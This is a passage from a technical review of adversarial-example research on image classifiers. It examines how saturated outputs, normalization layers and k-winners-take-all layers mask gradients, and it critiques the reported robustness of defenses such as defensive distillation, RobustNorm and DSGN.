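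In the saturated sigmoid network, 98.2% of the gradient elements were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. The remaining elements were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's. For 97.9% of images, every element was zero, so FGSM left them unchanged. On the other images, it succeeded 62% of the time.

Brendel and Bethge instead computed the gradient on a copy of the network with lower gain. For the single unit above, reducing the gain from 100 to 10 changes the sigmoid's input at x = 0.7 from 20 to 2 and leaves the threshold at x = 0.5. The slope with respect to x becomes about 1.05, so the attacker can tell which way to move the pixel. In a deep network the lower gain also changes what later layers receive, so the gradient is only an approximation (BPDA uses a similar idea). Brendel and Bethge used this gradient to construct FGSM images but tested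 them on the original saturated network, so a poor approximation could have made the attack fail but could not have produced false successes.

The saturated sigmoid network's accuracy fell from 96.6% under plain FGSM to 1.7%. The ordinary sigmoid network scored 2.5% under plain FGSM, so saturation had not made the network more robust. In the ReLU network the softmax had saturated, so Brendel and Bethge scaled down the softmax's inputs, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. The ordinary ReLU network scored 0.2%. Brendel and Bethge do not state their perturbation budget, but their ordinary networks did about as badly as Nayebi and Ganguli's, so the budget was probably similar.

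They also varied the gain of the copy. FGSM worked well when the gain was below a thousandth of the original. At higher gains, zeros appeared in the gradient, and the attack became less successful as the number of zeros grew. This is good evidence that the zeros stopped the attack.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original source code, so they could not rule out differences between their networks and Nayebi and Ganguli's. They claim only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect. They tested only MLPs, so the saturated CNN's 98.45% result remains unexamined. On that network's last layer, Nayebi and Ganguli used the logits themselves as the penalty, which rewards ever more negative logits. A saturated softmax is therefore a plausible explanation for the CNN's result too, though only a guess.

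They also did not repeat the long attacks with Adam and L-BFGS. The image kept changing in Nayebi and Ganguli's Adam run, so the gradient cannot have been exactly zero throughout. But a gradient that consists mostly of rounding error would also change the image, without helping the attack. Nayebi and Ganguli do not appear to have published a reply. The replicated MLPs were clearly not robust, and the original MLPs very likely weren't either.

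### Defensive distillation

Saturated outputs had already misled researchers once. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced defensive distillation, which trains a network in three steps:

1. Train a first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, such as 100.
2. Use its output probabilities as new labels for the training images, and train a second network of the same design on them at the same temperature.
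3. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The second network learns to make its logits about T times larger to compensate for the division. When the last step removes the division, the large logits saturate the softmax.

Distillation looked like a very strong defense. On MNIST, it reduced the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount from 95.89% to 0.45%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the success rate of FGSM at a budget of 0.3 fell similarly, from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

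*Distillation as a Defense* also measured the gradients on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their mean size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images before distillation and for 7,908 after. The experiments used 32-bit numbers, so most of these gradients had underflowed, but the paper interprets the change as a sign that the network had become smoother.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* attacked the logits directly and succeeded on every image. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the mean distance to an adversarial example on MNIST was uncorrelated with temperature (correlation −0.05). Distillation may still have moved the boundary a little. On CIFAR-10, the mean l2 distance to a randomly chosen wrong class was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one, which the paper treats as a slight difference. For reasons that remained unexplained, FGSM still failed after the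 attackers divided the logits by T, which should have restored its gradient. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defense and proposes a revised version.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

An attacker who divides the logits by T has to know that their size is the problem, and to choose a suitable divisor. Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to make this unnecessary. Written out, with z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits, it is

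DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all j ≠ y.

If the logits are 12, 9 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(12 − 9)/(12 − 2) = −0.3. Adding 100 to every logit changes neither difference, so the loss is still −0.3. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the loss either, because the factor cancels. Cross-entropy and the plain logit margin are also unchanged by a shift, but both depend on the scale of the logits.

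The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and turns positive only when the classifier is wrong. The attacker can raise it towards zero by closing the gap between the two largest logits while the third stays below them. For an attack that targets a chosen wrong class t, Croce and Hein put z_y − z_t in the numerator and include the fourth-largest logit in the denominator so that the loss can't become constant.

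The choice of loss greatly affects the measured robustness of some models. Under a version of PGD, switching from cross-entropy to DLR loss lowered one CIFAR-10 defense's accuracy from 79.67% to 44.50%, and another's from 89.48% to 0.49%. Yu and colleagues object that DLR ignores most of the logits, which may weaken it. They keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits, and report stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

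All these methods repair only the output layer. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, multiplied by the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input. If saturated sigmoids inside the network make that Jacobian zero, the gradient is zero whatever the loss. DLR should therefore work against Brendel and Bethge's ReLU network, where the softmax caused the problem. It would probably fail against their sigmoid network, where the gain of the hidden units had to be lowered.

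### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

Saturated outputs can also arise without any defense or special penalty, as Mahmood and colleagues found in their ballot classifiers. They trained six kinds of model, from a linear classifier with 2,001 parameters to image transformers with about 57 million. The images were only 40 × 50 pixels, and nearly every model was at least 99.9% accurate on clearly blank or filled bubbles. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so training on such an easy task can keep enlarging the logits after every answer is right.

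Mahmood and colleagues took 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that each model had classified correctly, and ran 20 steps of PGD on them at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. In a ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, the gradient at the first step was zero for all 1,000 images. In a small three-layer CNN with the same training, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and for none of the blank ones. The linear classifier had no zero gradients. They believe nobody had previously reported this kind of masking in undefended models.

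Mahmood and colleagues turned to the DLR loss, but it uses the third-largest logit, and a two-class model has only two. If the second-largest logit were used instead, the denominator would equal the size of the margin, so the loss would be exactly −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. They dropped the denominator, which leaves the negative of the logit margin. This loss depends on the scale of the logits again, but it bypasses the softmax. That is enough for an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, unless the gradient underflows elsewhere. Yu and colleagues' rescaling might also have worked, because it uses only the gap between the top two logits.

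The table gives robust accuracy under Croce and Hein's version of PGD with each loss. "Mixed" means the training images included both ambiguous marks and clear bubbles.

| Model | Training images | Budget | Cross-entropy | Modified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Clear | 64/255 | 100% | 58.4% |
| Small CNN | Clear | 255/255 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Small CNN | Mixed | 32/255 | 49.8% | 0% |
| VGG-16 (a deeper CNN) | Mixed | 255/255 | 45.3% | 0% |
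| ResNet-20 | Clear | 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Linear classifier | Clear | 64/255 | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| CaiT (a transformer) | Mixed | 64/255 | 9.0% | 9.2% |

At a budget of 255/255, any accuracy above zero is a sign that the attack has failed. The small CNN's 50% accuracy under cross-entropy is consistent with its gradients, which let the attack change the answer for every blank bubble but not start on the filled ones. VGG-16 showed a different warning sign, as its accuracy under cross-entropy rose from zero at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at 64/255 is also allowed at 255/255.

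The new loss made almost no difference to the linear classifier or CaiT, and the models with zero gradients kept some of their resistance. The small CNN trained on clear bubbles still scored 100% at 32/255, a budget at which the changes are easy to see, so its decision boundary may be that far away. Training on ambiguous marks lowered its score to zero.

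## Divisive, layer and batch normalization

A sigmoid unit saturates because of its own input, but in a normalizing layer a unit's slope also depends on the responses used to compute the divisor. Divisive normalization uses the responses of a pool of units to the same image. Layer normalization uses all the units in a layer, also for one image, while batch normalization uses one unit's responses to many images.

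### A divisor that all units share

Lian and Burkitt give a common form of divisive normalization:

y_i = γ · s_i^n / (ρ^n + Σ s_k^n), with the sum over all units k in the pool.

Here s_i is the response of unit i before normalization, and y_i is its response afterwards. The constant γ sets the largest possible response, n sets how steeply responses rise, and ρ is the input at which a unit on its own reaches half of γ. If D is the denominator and all responses are positive, the Jacobian is

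∂y_i/∂s_j = (γ n s_j^(n−1) / D) · (I_ij − s_i^n / D),

where I_ij is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Raising one unit's input increases its own output and lowers every other unit's. Once the responses are much larger than ρ, multiplying all of them by t divides every entry of the Jacobian by about t, so strong inputs have small gradients.

These small gradients need not mean that the network is robust. Suppose a layer divides all its units, h, by the same positive number D(h), and a linear readout without a bias follows. The logit of class c, with weights w_c, is then

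z_c = w_c · (h/D) = (w_c · h)/D.

Divisive normalization divides every class's logit by the same positive D, so the division changes no prediction. The exponent n, however, acts on each unit separately and can change predictions.

The divisor varies with the input, so it can rotate the gradient as well as shrink it. Take a classifier with margin x₁ − x₂ at the point (2, 1), and divide the margin by D = 1 + x₁² + x₂², which is 6 there. By the quotient rule, the new gradient is (1, −1)/6 − (4, 2)/36.

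| | Plain margin | Divided margin |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 0.167 |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (0.056, −0.222) |
| Gradient's l2 norm | 1.414 | 0.229 |
| True l2 distance to the boundary | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| First-order estimate of that distance | 0.707 | 0.728 |

The gradient is about six times smaller and has turned by about 31 degrees, but the boundary has not moved. The distance estimate is only 3% too high. An l2 attacker who follows the new gradient in a straight line has to travel 0.825 to reach the boundary. An l-infinity attacker is unaffected, because the signs of the gradient are the same.

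At other points the same divisor defeats sign-based attacks. At (3, 0), D is 10 and the gradient of the divided margin is (−0.08, −0.1), so a sign-based attack to lower the margin raises both values equally. This increases D but leaves x₁ − x₂ at 3. With a budget of 1.6, PGD that starts at (3, 0) ends at (4.6, 1.6), which the classifier still gets right, even though it misclassifies (1.4, 1.6), which is also within the budget. A random start at (2, 1) would lead the attack across the boundary, as would treating D as a constant during differentiation.

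### When the divisor does change predictions

The proof fails in four situations, all of them common:

- **Bias.** Suppose the readout adds 0.2 to the second class's logit. At (2, 1), the plain margin is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, but the divided margin is 0.167 − 0.2 = −0.033, so the label changes.
- **Separate local pools.** If the divisor is 6 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, the outputs are 0.33 and 0.5, and the second class wins. Image networks often compute a separate divisor at each location.
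- **A later nonlinearity.** A ReLU without a bias is harmless, but a unit that responds only to inputs above 0.5 would respond to 2 and not to 2/6.
- **Retraining.** The proof compares two networks with identical weights. Training with the layer in place produces different weights, and the new boundary can be closer to the images or farther away.

In *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*, Miller et al. (2022) trained networks using divisive normalization with local pools and learned parameters. Adding the normalization generally raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The decision boundary must have moved, since accuracy changed, but accuracy on unaltered images does not show whether the boundary moved farther from those images.

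### Layer normalization and the scale of the input

Layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of a layer's N units from each unit and divides by their standard deviation σ. For y_i = (h_i − μ)/σ, the Jacobian is

∂y_i/∂h_j = (1/σ) · (I_ij − 1/N − y_i y_j/N).

The two subtracted terms remove two directions from the gradient, neither of which affects the output. One direction adds the same amount to every unit, and the other stretches all units away from their mean.

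If the layer directly follows a linear layer without a bias, the network as a whole ignores the scale of its input. (Implementations add a small constant to avoid division by zero, so this is not quite exact.) In symbols, f(αx) = f(x) for every positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α, at α = 1, gives

x · ∇f(x) = 0,

so the gradient is orthogonal to the input. Differentiating with respect to x instead gives

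∇f(αx) = ∇f(x)/α,

so doubling every pixel value halves the gradient.

In this case the smaller gradient goes with a longer distance to the boundary. If every positive multiple of an image has the same label, the boundary is made up of rays from the origin, and doubling the image doubles its distance from them. Suppose we divide x₁ − x₂ by the length of x. At (2, 1) the gradient norm is 0.6 and the boundary is 0.707 away. At (4, 2) the gradient norm is 0.3 and the distance is 1.414. But the plain margin x₁ − x₂ has the same boundary and the same distances, so the normalization adds no robustness. Training also can't shrink the input gradient by enlarging the weights in front of the layer. Doubling those weights halves the layer's own gradient, but it also doubles the hidden units' response to each pixel, so the two effects cancel.

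### Batch normalization at test time

During training, batch normalization computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each unit over a batch of images. It then outputs γ(h − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are learned constants. At test time the network normally stops using the batch and substitutes running averages, μ̂ and σ̂, which it collected during training. The layer then computes

y = a·h + b, with a = γ/σ̂ and b = β − aμ̂.

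Both a and b are fixed numbers, so the layer is an affine map with a constant gradient. One can fold a and b into the weights and bias of the preceding layer and delete the batch normalization layer without changing the network's outputs or gradients for any image. Batch normalization therefore can't mask gradients by itself at test time, and any effect on robustness must come from the weights that training produces.

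The constant a still matters for how strongly a network responds to small changes. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) limits the spectral norm of convolutional layers, the most a layer can stretch any input, and reports that tighter limits led to larger spectral norms in the batch normalization layers. Limiting the spectral norm of the two layers combined avoids this compensation.

### Batch normalization and vulnerability

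Several groups have trained the same networks with and without batch normalization and found that adding it makes them easier to attack. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, mainly used VGG networks, a convolutional design that predates batch normalization and can train without it. They ran 20 steps of PGD. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, added residual networks and an l2 attack with a budget of 0.25. Each table cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then under PGD.

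| Study | Network and data | Without batch normalization | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | VGG8, SVHN (house numbers) | 92.60% / 27.1% | 94.46% / 10% |
| Galloway and colleagues | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% / 52.9% | 88.7% / 35.7% |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 92.15% / 29.24% | 95.6% / 9.15% |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.60% / 28.00% | 76.54% / 19.50% |

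The rows from Galloway and colleagues use an l-infinity budget of 0.03, which is effectively much smaller than the usual 0.031 for CIFAR-10. They rescaled the pixel values to run from −2 to 2, so 0.03 is only about 2 of the 256 brightness levels, while the usual budget is about 8. This helps explain how an undefended network kept 52.9% accuracy.

In a small fully connected network on MNIST, adding a single batch normalization layer left accuracy on unaltered digits almost the same but reduced accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9%. Replacing batch normalization with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, improved robustness. On digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, with the same weight decay in both cases, the network was 87.9% accurate under attack without batch normalization and 66.2% accurate with it.

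Masked gradients could explain these results if the unnormalized networks had misleading gradients and only looked more robust. Test-time batch normalization can't mask gradients itself. The ImageNet results gave some reason to suspect masking in the unnormalized networks. On noisy images, a VGG-16 had the right label among its top five answers 65.36% of the time with batch normalization and 60.67% without it. Under PGD, the figures were 21.96% with it and 32.81% without it.

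Galloway and colleagues checked for masking by making adversarial examples on one network and testing them on another. The unnormalized VGG-11 correctly classified 58.8% of the examples made on the normalized VGG-11, while the normalized network correctly classified 42.4% of those made on the unnormalized one. They concluded that masking was not responsible. But this comparison also depends on which network makes examples that transfer better, and Benz and colleagues found that networks without batch normalization do. When all the examples came from the unnormalized VGG-11, the normalized VGG-16 scored higher than the unnormalized VGG-16, 49.6% against 43.8%. A white-box attack provides better evidence against masking. It reduced the unnormalized VGG-11's accuracy to 1.2%, so the network's gradients were clearly usable for the attack.

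Benz and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits and so avoids a saturated softmax. On ImageNet it gave nearly the same figures as PGD. On CIFAR-10, the unnormalized ResNet50's accuracy was 17.09%, down from 29.24% under PGD, while the normalized network's fell only from 9.15% to 8.72%. The unnormalized network was still more robust, but its lead shrank from 20 points to about 8, so part of its apparent advantage came from a weak attack.

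They found similar drops with other kinds of normalization. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50's accuracy under the l2 attack was 7.24% with layer normalization and 6.43% with group normalization, which pools over subsets of channels. To explain this, they compared the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy, and found that the two were less similar in normalized networks. A gradient that changes quickly should make attacks harder, so their greater success on normalized networks is further evidence that the boundary is closer. Their own explanation is that normalization makes a network more likely to use patterns that predict the label well but that small perturbations can destroy.

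*Why does batch normalization induce the model vulnerability* (2022) attributes the vulnerability to a decision boundary with a narrower margin between classes. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes removing the layers during adversarial training, on the grounds that one set of statistics fits clean and adversarial images poorly. In the tests by Benz and colleagues, however, batch normalization had little influence on gradient similarity in adversarially trained networks.

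### RobustNorm and statistics from the test batch

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, argue that the running averages make networks vulnerable because adversarial perturbations shift the mean and variance of hidden units, so averages from clean images no longer fit. To test this, they replaced the running averages in trained networks with statistics from the batch of 128 test images being classified. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20's accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, although its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD rose from 7.7% to 69.3%.

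This change makes the layer more than an affine map. Its Jacobian across the B images in a batch has the same form as layer normalization's, with images in place of units:

∂y_i/∂h_j = (1/σ) · (I_ij − 1/B − y_i y_j/B).

The last two terms are usually small if an attacker changes only one of 128 images, but they matter a great deal if the attacker changes all of them. For example, raising a hidden unit by the same amount for every image raises the batch mean by that amount, so the layer cancels the change. An attacker who treats the statistics as fixed will use part of the budget on shifts that the layer removes. A proper test would optimize all 128 images together and differentiate through the mean and the standard deviation.

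Awais and colleagues do not state whether their attacks did this. If they generated the images against the network with running averages and switched the statistics afterwards, they measured how well an attack transfers to a changed network. The rise from 23.1% to 46.6% is consistent with their hypothesis, but it would also occur if the attack was optimized against a different function from the one tested.

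Networks that never use running averages provide a cleaner comparison, because each image's output doesn't depend on the other images. Here the differences were much smaller. Under PGD, a ResNet20 scored 23.8% with batch normalization, 30.1% with layer normalization and 29.0% with no normalization. A version with Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that normalization is unnecessary, scored 39.0%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, however, Fixup scored 17.9%, below batch normalization's 23.7%, which contradicts Awais and colleagues' conclusion that these alternatives always beat batch normalization.

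Their replacement layer, RobustNorm, subtracts the mean and divides by r^p, where r is the range of the unit's responses in the batch and p is usually 0.2. They trained networks with this layer from scratch and reported large gains on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Layer | Accuracy under PGD | Under Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet38 | Batch normalization | 20.80% | 12.74% |
| ResNet38 | RobustNorm | 72.28% | 29.17% |
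| VGG16 | Batch normalization | 51.52% | 30.13% |
| VGG16 | RobustNorm | 79.28% | 50.10% |

For ResNet38, RobustNorm's gain over batch normalization is 51 points under PGD but only 16 under the attack on the logits. The two attacks limit perturbations differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is only 8 points with batch normalization, compared with 43 with RobustNorm. This suggests that PGD was failing against RobustNorm, perhaps because the softmax was saturated. PGD on the logit margin, at the same budget, would have tested this. A variant that uses a running average for the mean did about as well, but its range still came from the test batch, so the question about differentiation applies to it too. The later journal version, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023), describes RobustNorm as "first steps" towards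 a solution.

Using the test batch also creates new ways to attack. Wu, Jia and colleagues showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that when a model adapts to each test batch, a small fraction of malicious images can make it misclassify the harmless images in the same batch, even if the attacker can't alter those images.

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that batch statistics can make a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, grow exponentially with depth. This can happen even when every weight matrix is orthogonal, and so preserves lengths, and normalization is the only nonlinearity. The proof uses two almost identical input matrices. One has reduced rank, meaning that some of its columns are combinations of others, and the other barely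 has full rank. Each normalization step enlarges the difference between them, until the outputs are far apart. With a linear readout, an exponentially small perturbation can then change the label of an input that had a sizeable margin. This sensitivity comes from a real decision boundary close to the input, not from a misleading gradient.

The theorem describes a worst case. In the paper's experiments, the differences between random pairs of nearby inputs did not grow exponentially. In a separate test of a ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, noise that adds new directions to an image's pixel matrix did more damage than equally strong noise that does not. This loosely fits the paper's explanation, but each row of the theorem's matrix is a different input in a batch, while the experiment's matrix is a single image. The experiment also used structured noise rather than an adversarial attack.

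Other recent work keeps the normalization but changes the statistics it uses. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also finds that attacks shift the means and variances of features, and resamples both at random to undo the shift. A failed attack on this defence would be weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker had averaged gradients over the randomness. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) reports better accuracy and robustness from shrinkage, a classical method that reduces the error of noisy estimates by pulling them towards a common value. If the resulting statistics are fixed at test time, the layer is still an affine map, so any improvement must come from training.

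### Divisive normalization in models of the visual cortex

Neuroscience-inspired networks with divisive normalization have mostly done well on common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. These corruptions are not designed to fool a particular network, so good results on them are weak evidence of how far inputs are from the decision boundary.

VOneNetDN adds divisive normalization to VOneNet, a network whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions* reports that VOneNetDN kept 99% of a standard network's accuracy on clean images and improved accuracy on corrupted images by 18% in relative terms. Because the comparison is with a standard network, the 18% includes any contribution from the rest of the VOneNet stage. Adding normalization alone may do much less. In *Explaining V1 Properties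 with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), a ResNet50 with a tuned form of divisive normalization scored 20.5% on noisy images and 23.7% on blurred ones, compared with 20.7% and 23.0% for the ordinary ResNet50. None of these figures measure accuracy under adversarial attack.

Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks*, did test attacks. They replaced the first six blocks of a VGG-16 with blocks that encourage a few strong responses. An extra training objective strengthens the most active units at each location (the Hebbian part) and weakens the rest (the anti-Hebbian part). Each block then applies divisive normalization,

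z_k = y_k / (σM_max + (1 − σ)M),

where M is the mean response of all units at that location, M_max is the largest such mean anywhere in the image, and σ is a constant, here 0.1. The M_max term keeps weak, noisy locations from producing strong outputs. Finally, the block sets about 80% of activations to zero. The divisor differs between locations and a threshold follows it, so these blocks can change predictions and the proof above does not apply.

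On a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, mean accuracy rose from 53.0% for the ordinary VGG-16 to 67.7%, compared with 63.1% for an adversarially trained network. The gains under attack were smaller. The next table shows accuracy under attack and under random noise, including for versions with one component removed. The attack results come from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

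| Version | Clean | Random noise | l-infinity attack, 2/255 | l2 attack, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Full model | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Batch in place of divisive normalization | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| No Hebbian/anti-Hebbian objective | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| No thresholding | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

Divisive normalization contributed about 9 to 10 points under attack, but only in combination with the other components. Without thresholding, the network with divisive normalization did better than the ordinary VGG-16 under random noise but far worse under attack. An improvement on noisy images therefore can't replace a test with an attack, even within one family of models.

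Cekic and colleagues say that gradient-free attacks gave no additional benefit and conclude that masking doesn't explain the gains. They also found that the smallest successful perturbations were larger for their model in all four norms tested, which supports the view that the boundary really did move, though modestly. But they don't report separate figures for the gradient-free attacks, and the thresholds and the maximum M_max both create places where the gradient is zero or changes abruptly. Replacing those operations with smooth substitutes in the attack would make a stronger test. Even if the reported accuracy is correct, 21.5% at a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget is far below what adversarial training achieves.

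### A defense that normalizes features and weights

*Enhancing DNN Adversarial Robustness via Dual Stochasticity and Geometric Normalization* (Wu and Han, 2025) reports much larger gains. Its method, DSGN, adds random noise to the features in the last hidden layer and to the classifier's weights. It then divides the feature vector and each class's weight vector by their own lengths, so that each logit depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Wu and Han argue that this makes attacks on the size of the features ineffective, because an attacker has to change the angle.

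For the features, this argument describes a property that a linear classifier without a bias already has. Lengthening or shortening the feature vector doesn't change which logit is largest, so an attacker already had to change the vector's direction. Dividing by the feature length divides every logit by the same number, so it doesn't move the decision boundary. But normalizing the weights can change predictions, because each class's logit is divided by the length of its own weight vector. Wu and Han's training algorithm also adds a bias, so the feature length can affect predictions, and retraining can move the boundary further.

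On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, DSGN scored 92.21% on clean images, 80.43% under 20 steps of PGD and 84.52% under AutoAttack. Most of this robustness comes from the noise. An undefended ResNet-18 scored 2.3% under PGD, adding noise to the features raised this to 75.2%, and adding noise to the weights raised it to 77.2%. Normalization added only about 3 more points.

The AutoAttack result is a warning sign because AutoAttack combines several strong attacks and should leave accuracy no higher than plain PGD does. This held for an adversarially trained network without noise, where accuracy was 47.69% under AutoAttack and 52.16% under PGD. But for DSGN and four of the five other randomized defenses in the same comparison, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. The noise probably disrupts the attack, so the 84.52% result is weak evidence about where the decision boundary is.

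Wu and Han ran several checks for masked gradients. They report that PGD was stronger than both FGSM and black-box attacks that change one or two pixels. The comparison with the pixel attacks is weak evidence, because changing two pixels by any amount is a different budget from changing every pixel slightly. For the same reason, it proves nothing that changing three pixels reduced accuracy to 75.0%, below the PGD figure. A transfer attack at 8/255 would have been more informative.

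Their most relevant check averaged the gradient over 80 random draws, and accuracy fell only to 78.32%. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that individual gradients are too noisy to follow. But averaging cannot restore a gradient that saturation has made too small, or correct for a divisor that rotates it. DSGN's noise would also exclude it from RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses whose rules on Ecosyste.ms allow only models with no randomness at test time and with generally nonzero gradients. According to those rules, defenses that break these conditions often only make gradient attacks harder, without becoming substantially more robust.

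## Layers that keep only the largest activations

A k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) layer keeps its k largest activations unchanged and sets all the others to zero. Divisive normalization, by contrast, weakens a unit when its neighbours respond strongly but rarely silences it. Xiao and colleagues proposed k-WTA as a replacement for the ReLU throughout a network. They fix the share of active units, γ, so a layer of 1,000 units with γ = 0.1 keeps 100. In a convolutional network, each k-WTA layer selects the largest activations across all its channels and positions.

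The layer adds little computation. Networks with a small γ train slowly, so Xiao and colleagues start at γ = 0.2 and lower it in small steps.

### When one winner replaces another

Suppose a layer has three units and keeps the two largest activations. For a pixel value x, the units' activations are 2, 1.5 − x and 0.5 + x. The logit margin is the first unit's output, minus the second's, minus three times the third's.

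| Pixel value | Before the layer | After the layer | Margin | Slope of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 2, 1.001, 0.999 | 2, 1.001, 0 | 0.999 | +1 |
| 0.501 | 2, 0.999, 1.001 | 2, 0, 1.001 | −1.003 | −3 |

The pixel changes by about half of one brightness level, yet the third unit replaces the second and the label changes. In general, when unit j replaces unit i, both have the same activation, a, and the input to the next layer jumps by

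(W_j − W_i) · a,

where W_i holds the weights that unit i's output feeds into. Here the jump is (−3 + 1) · 1 = −2. Lowering γ makes the jumps larger, because a unit then needs a higher activation to be among the winners.

While the winners stay the same in every layer, the network is a linear function of the image and its gradient is exact. The slope is +1 from x = 0.499 down to x = 0, so an attacker following the gradient lowers x, but the margin is still 0.5 at x = 0. Raising x by just over 0.001 changes the label, because the winners change and the margin jumps. Dividing the margin at x = 0.499 by the slope gives an estimated distance of 0.999, almost a thousand times too large. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but its pieces meet at their edges, so its margin can't jump.

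### Dense jumps and successful training

Xiao and colleagues prove that these jumps are close together in a wide layer. Their theorem covers one layer with random weights and no biases, like a layer before training. Multiplying an input by a positive constant doesn't change which units win, so the theorem uses only sideways distance, meaning distance at right angles to the input. If the layer is wide enough, then with very high probability every input beyond a small sideways distance has a different set of winners. The required width grows slightly faster than m/(γβ), where m is the number of input values and β is the square of the ratio of that sideways distance to the input's length. Halving the distance therefore requires a little more than four times as many units.

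The theorem supports the claim that gradients are valid only in tiny regions. It doesn't limit how many of the jumps change the label, so it gives no reason to expect the decision boundary to be far away.

A second theorem suggests why the same jumps need not ruin training, which follows gradients with respect to the weights. If no two training images are multiples of each other and the layer is wide enough, their sets of winners probably don't overlap. Training can then adjust the weights that one image uses without disturbing the others. But the proof fixes the number of winners, k, while the width grows. When k is instead a tenth of the width (γ = 0.1), at most ten images can have completely separate winners, far fewer than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

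Xiao and colleagues accept that the sets overlap weakly in practice, and their less formal explanation is more convincing. A small change to the weights changes the winning activations for only a few images, and the training loss sums over many images, so the jumps for individual images hardly show. Their plots of the loss during training show mostly smooth changes. An attacker works on one image at a time, so the jumps are not averaged out.

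### The reported robustness

Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. The next table gives their results with 10% of units active. The momentum attack is a version of PGD that carries part of each step's direction into the next. For the transfer attack, they ran PGD on an ordinary VGG-19 network and tested the resulting images on the other networks.

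| Training | Activation | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Momentum | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.3% | 27.9% | 13.1% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 46.3% | 43.6% | 45.9% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 51.4% | 64.4% | 50.7% | 73.4% |

With adversarial training, the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tested was 50.7% for k-WTA and 43.6% for ReLU. The gains were similar with two other network designs and on SVHN. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, k-WTA raised accuracy from zero to 62.2% without adversarial training.

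Lowering γ towards about 0.1 raised robust accuracy and barely affected clean accuracy, but going much lower reduced both. Xiao and colleagues attribute this peak to two opposing effects. A smaller γ makes each jump larger, but it also spaces the jumps farther apart, which exposes more usable gradient. On this explanation, the reported robustness depends on how much the jumps disrupt the attack.

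### The case that attackers could not get around it

Xiao and colleagues knew that earlier defenses with obfuscated gradients had failed, and gave two reasons why theirs was different. First, they knew of no smooth function that BPDA could substitute for a k-WTA layer. Second, even if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would accumulate until the estimated gradient was useless.

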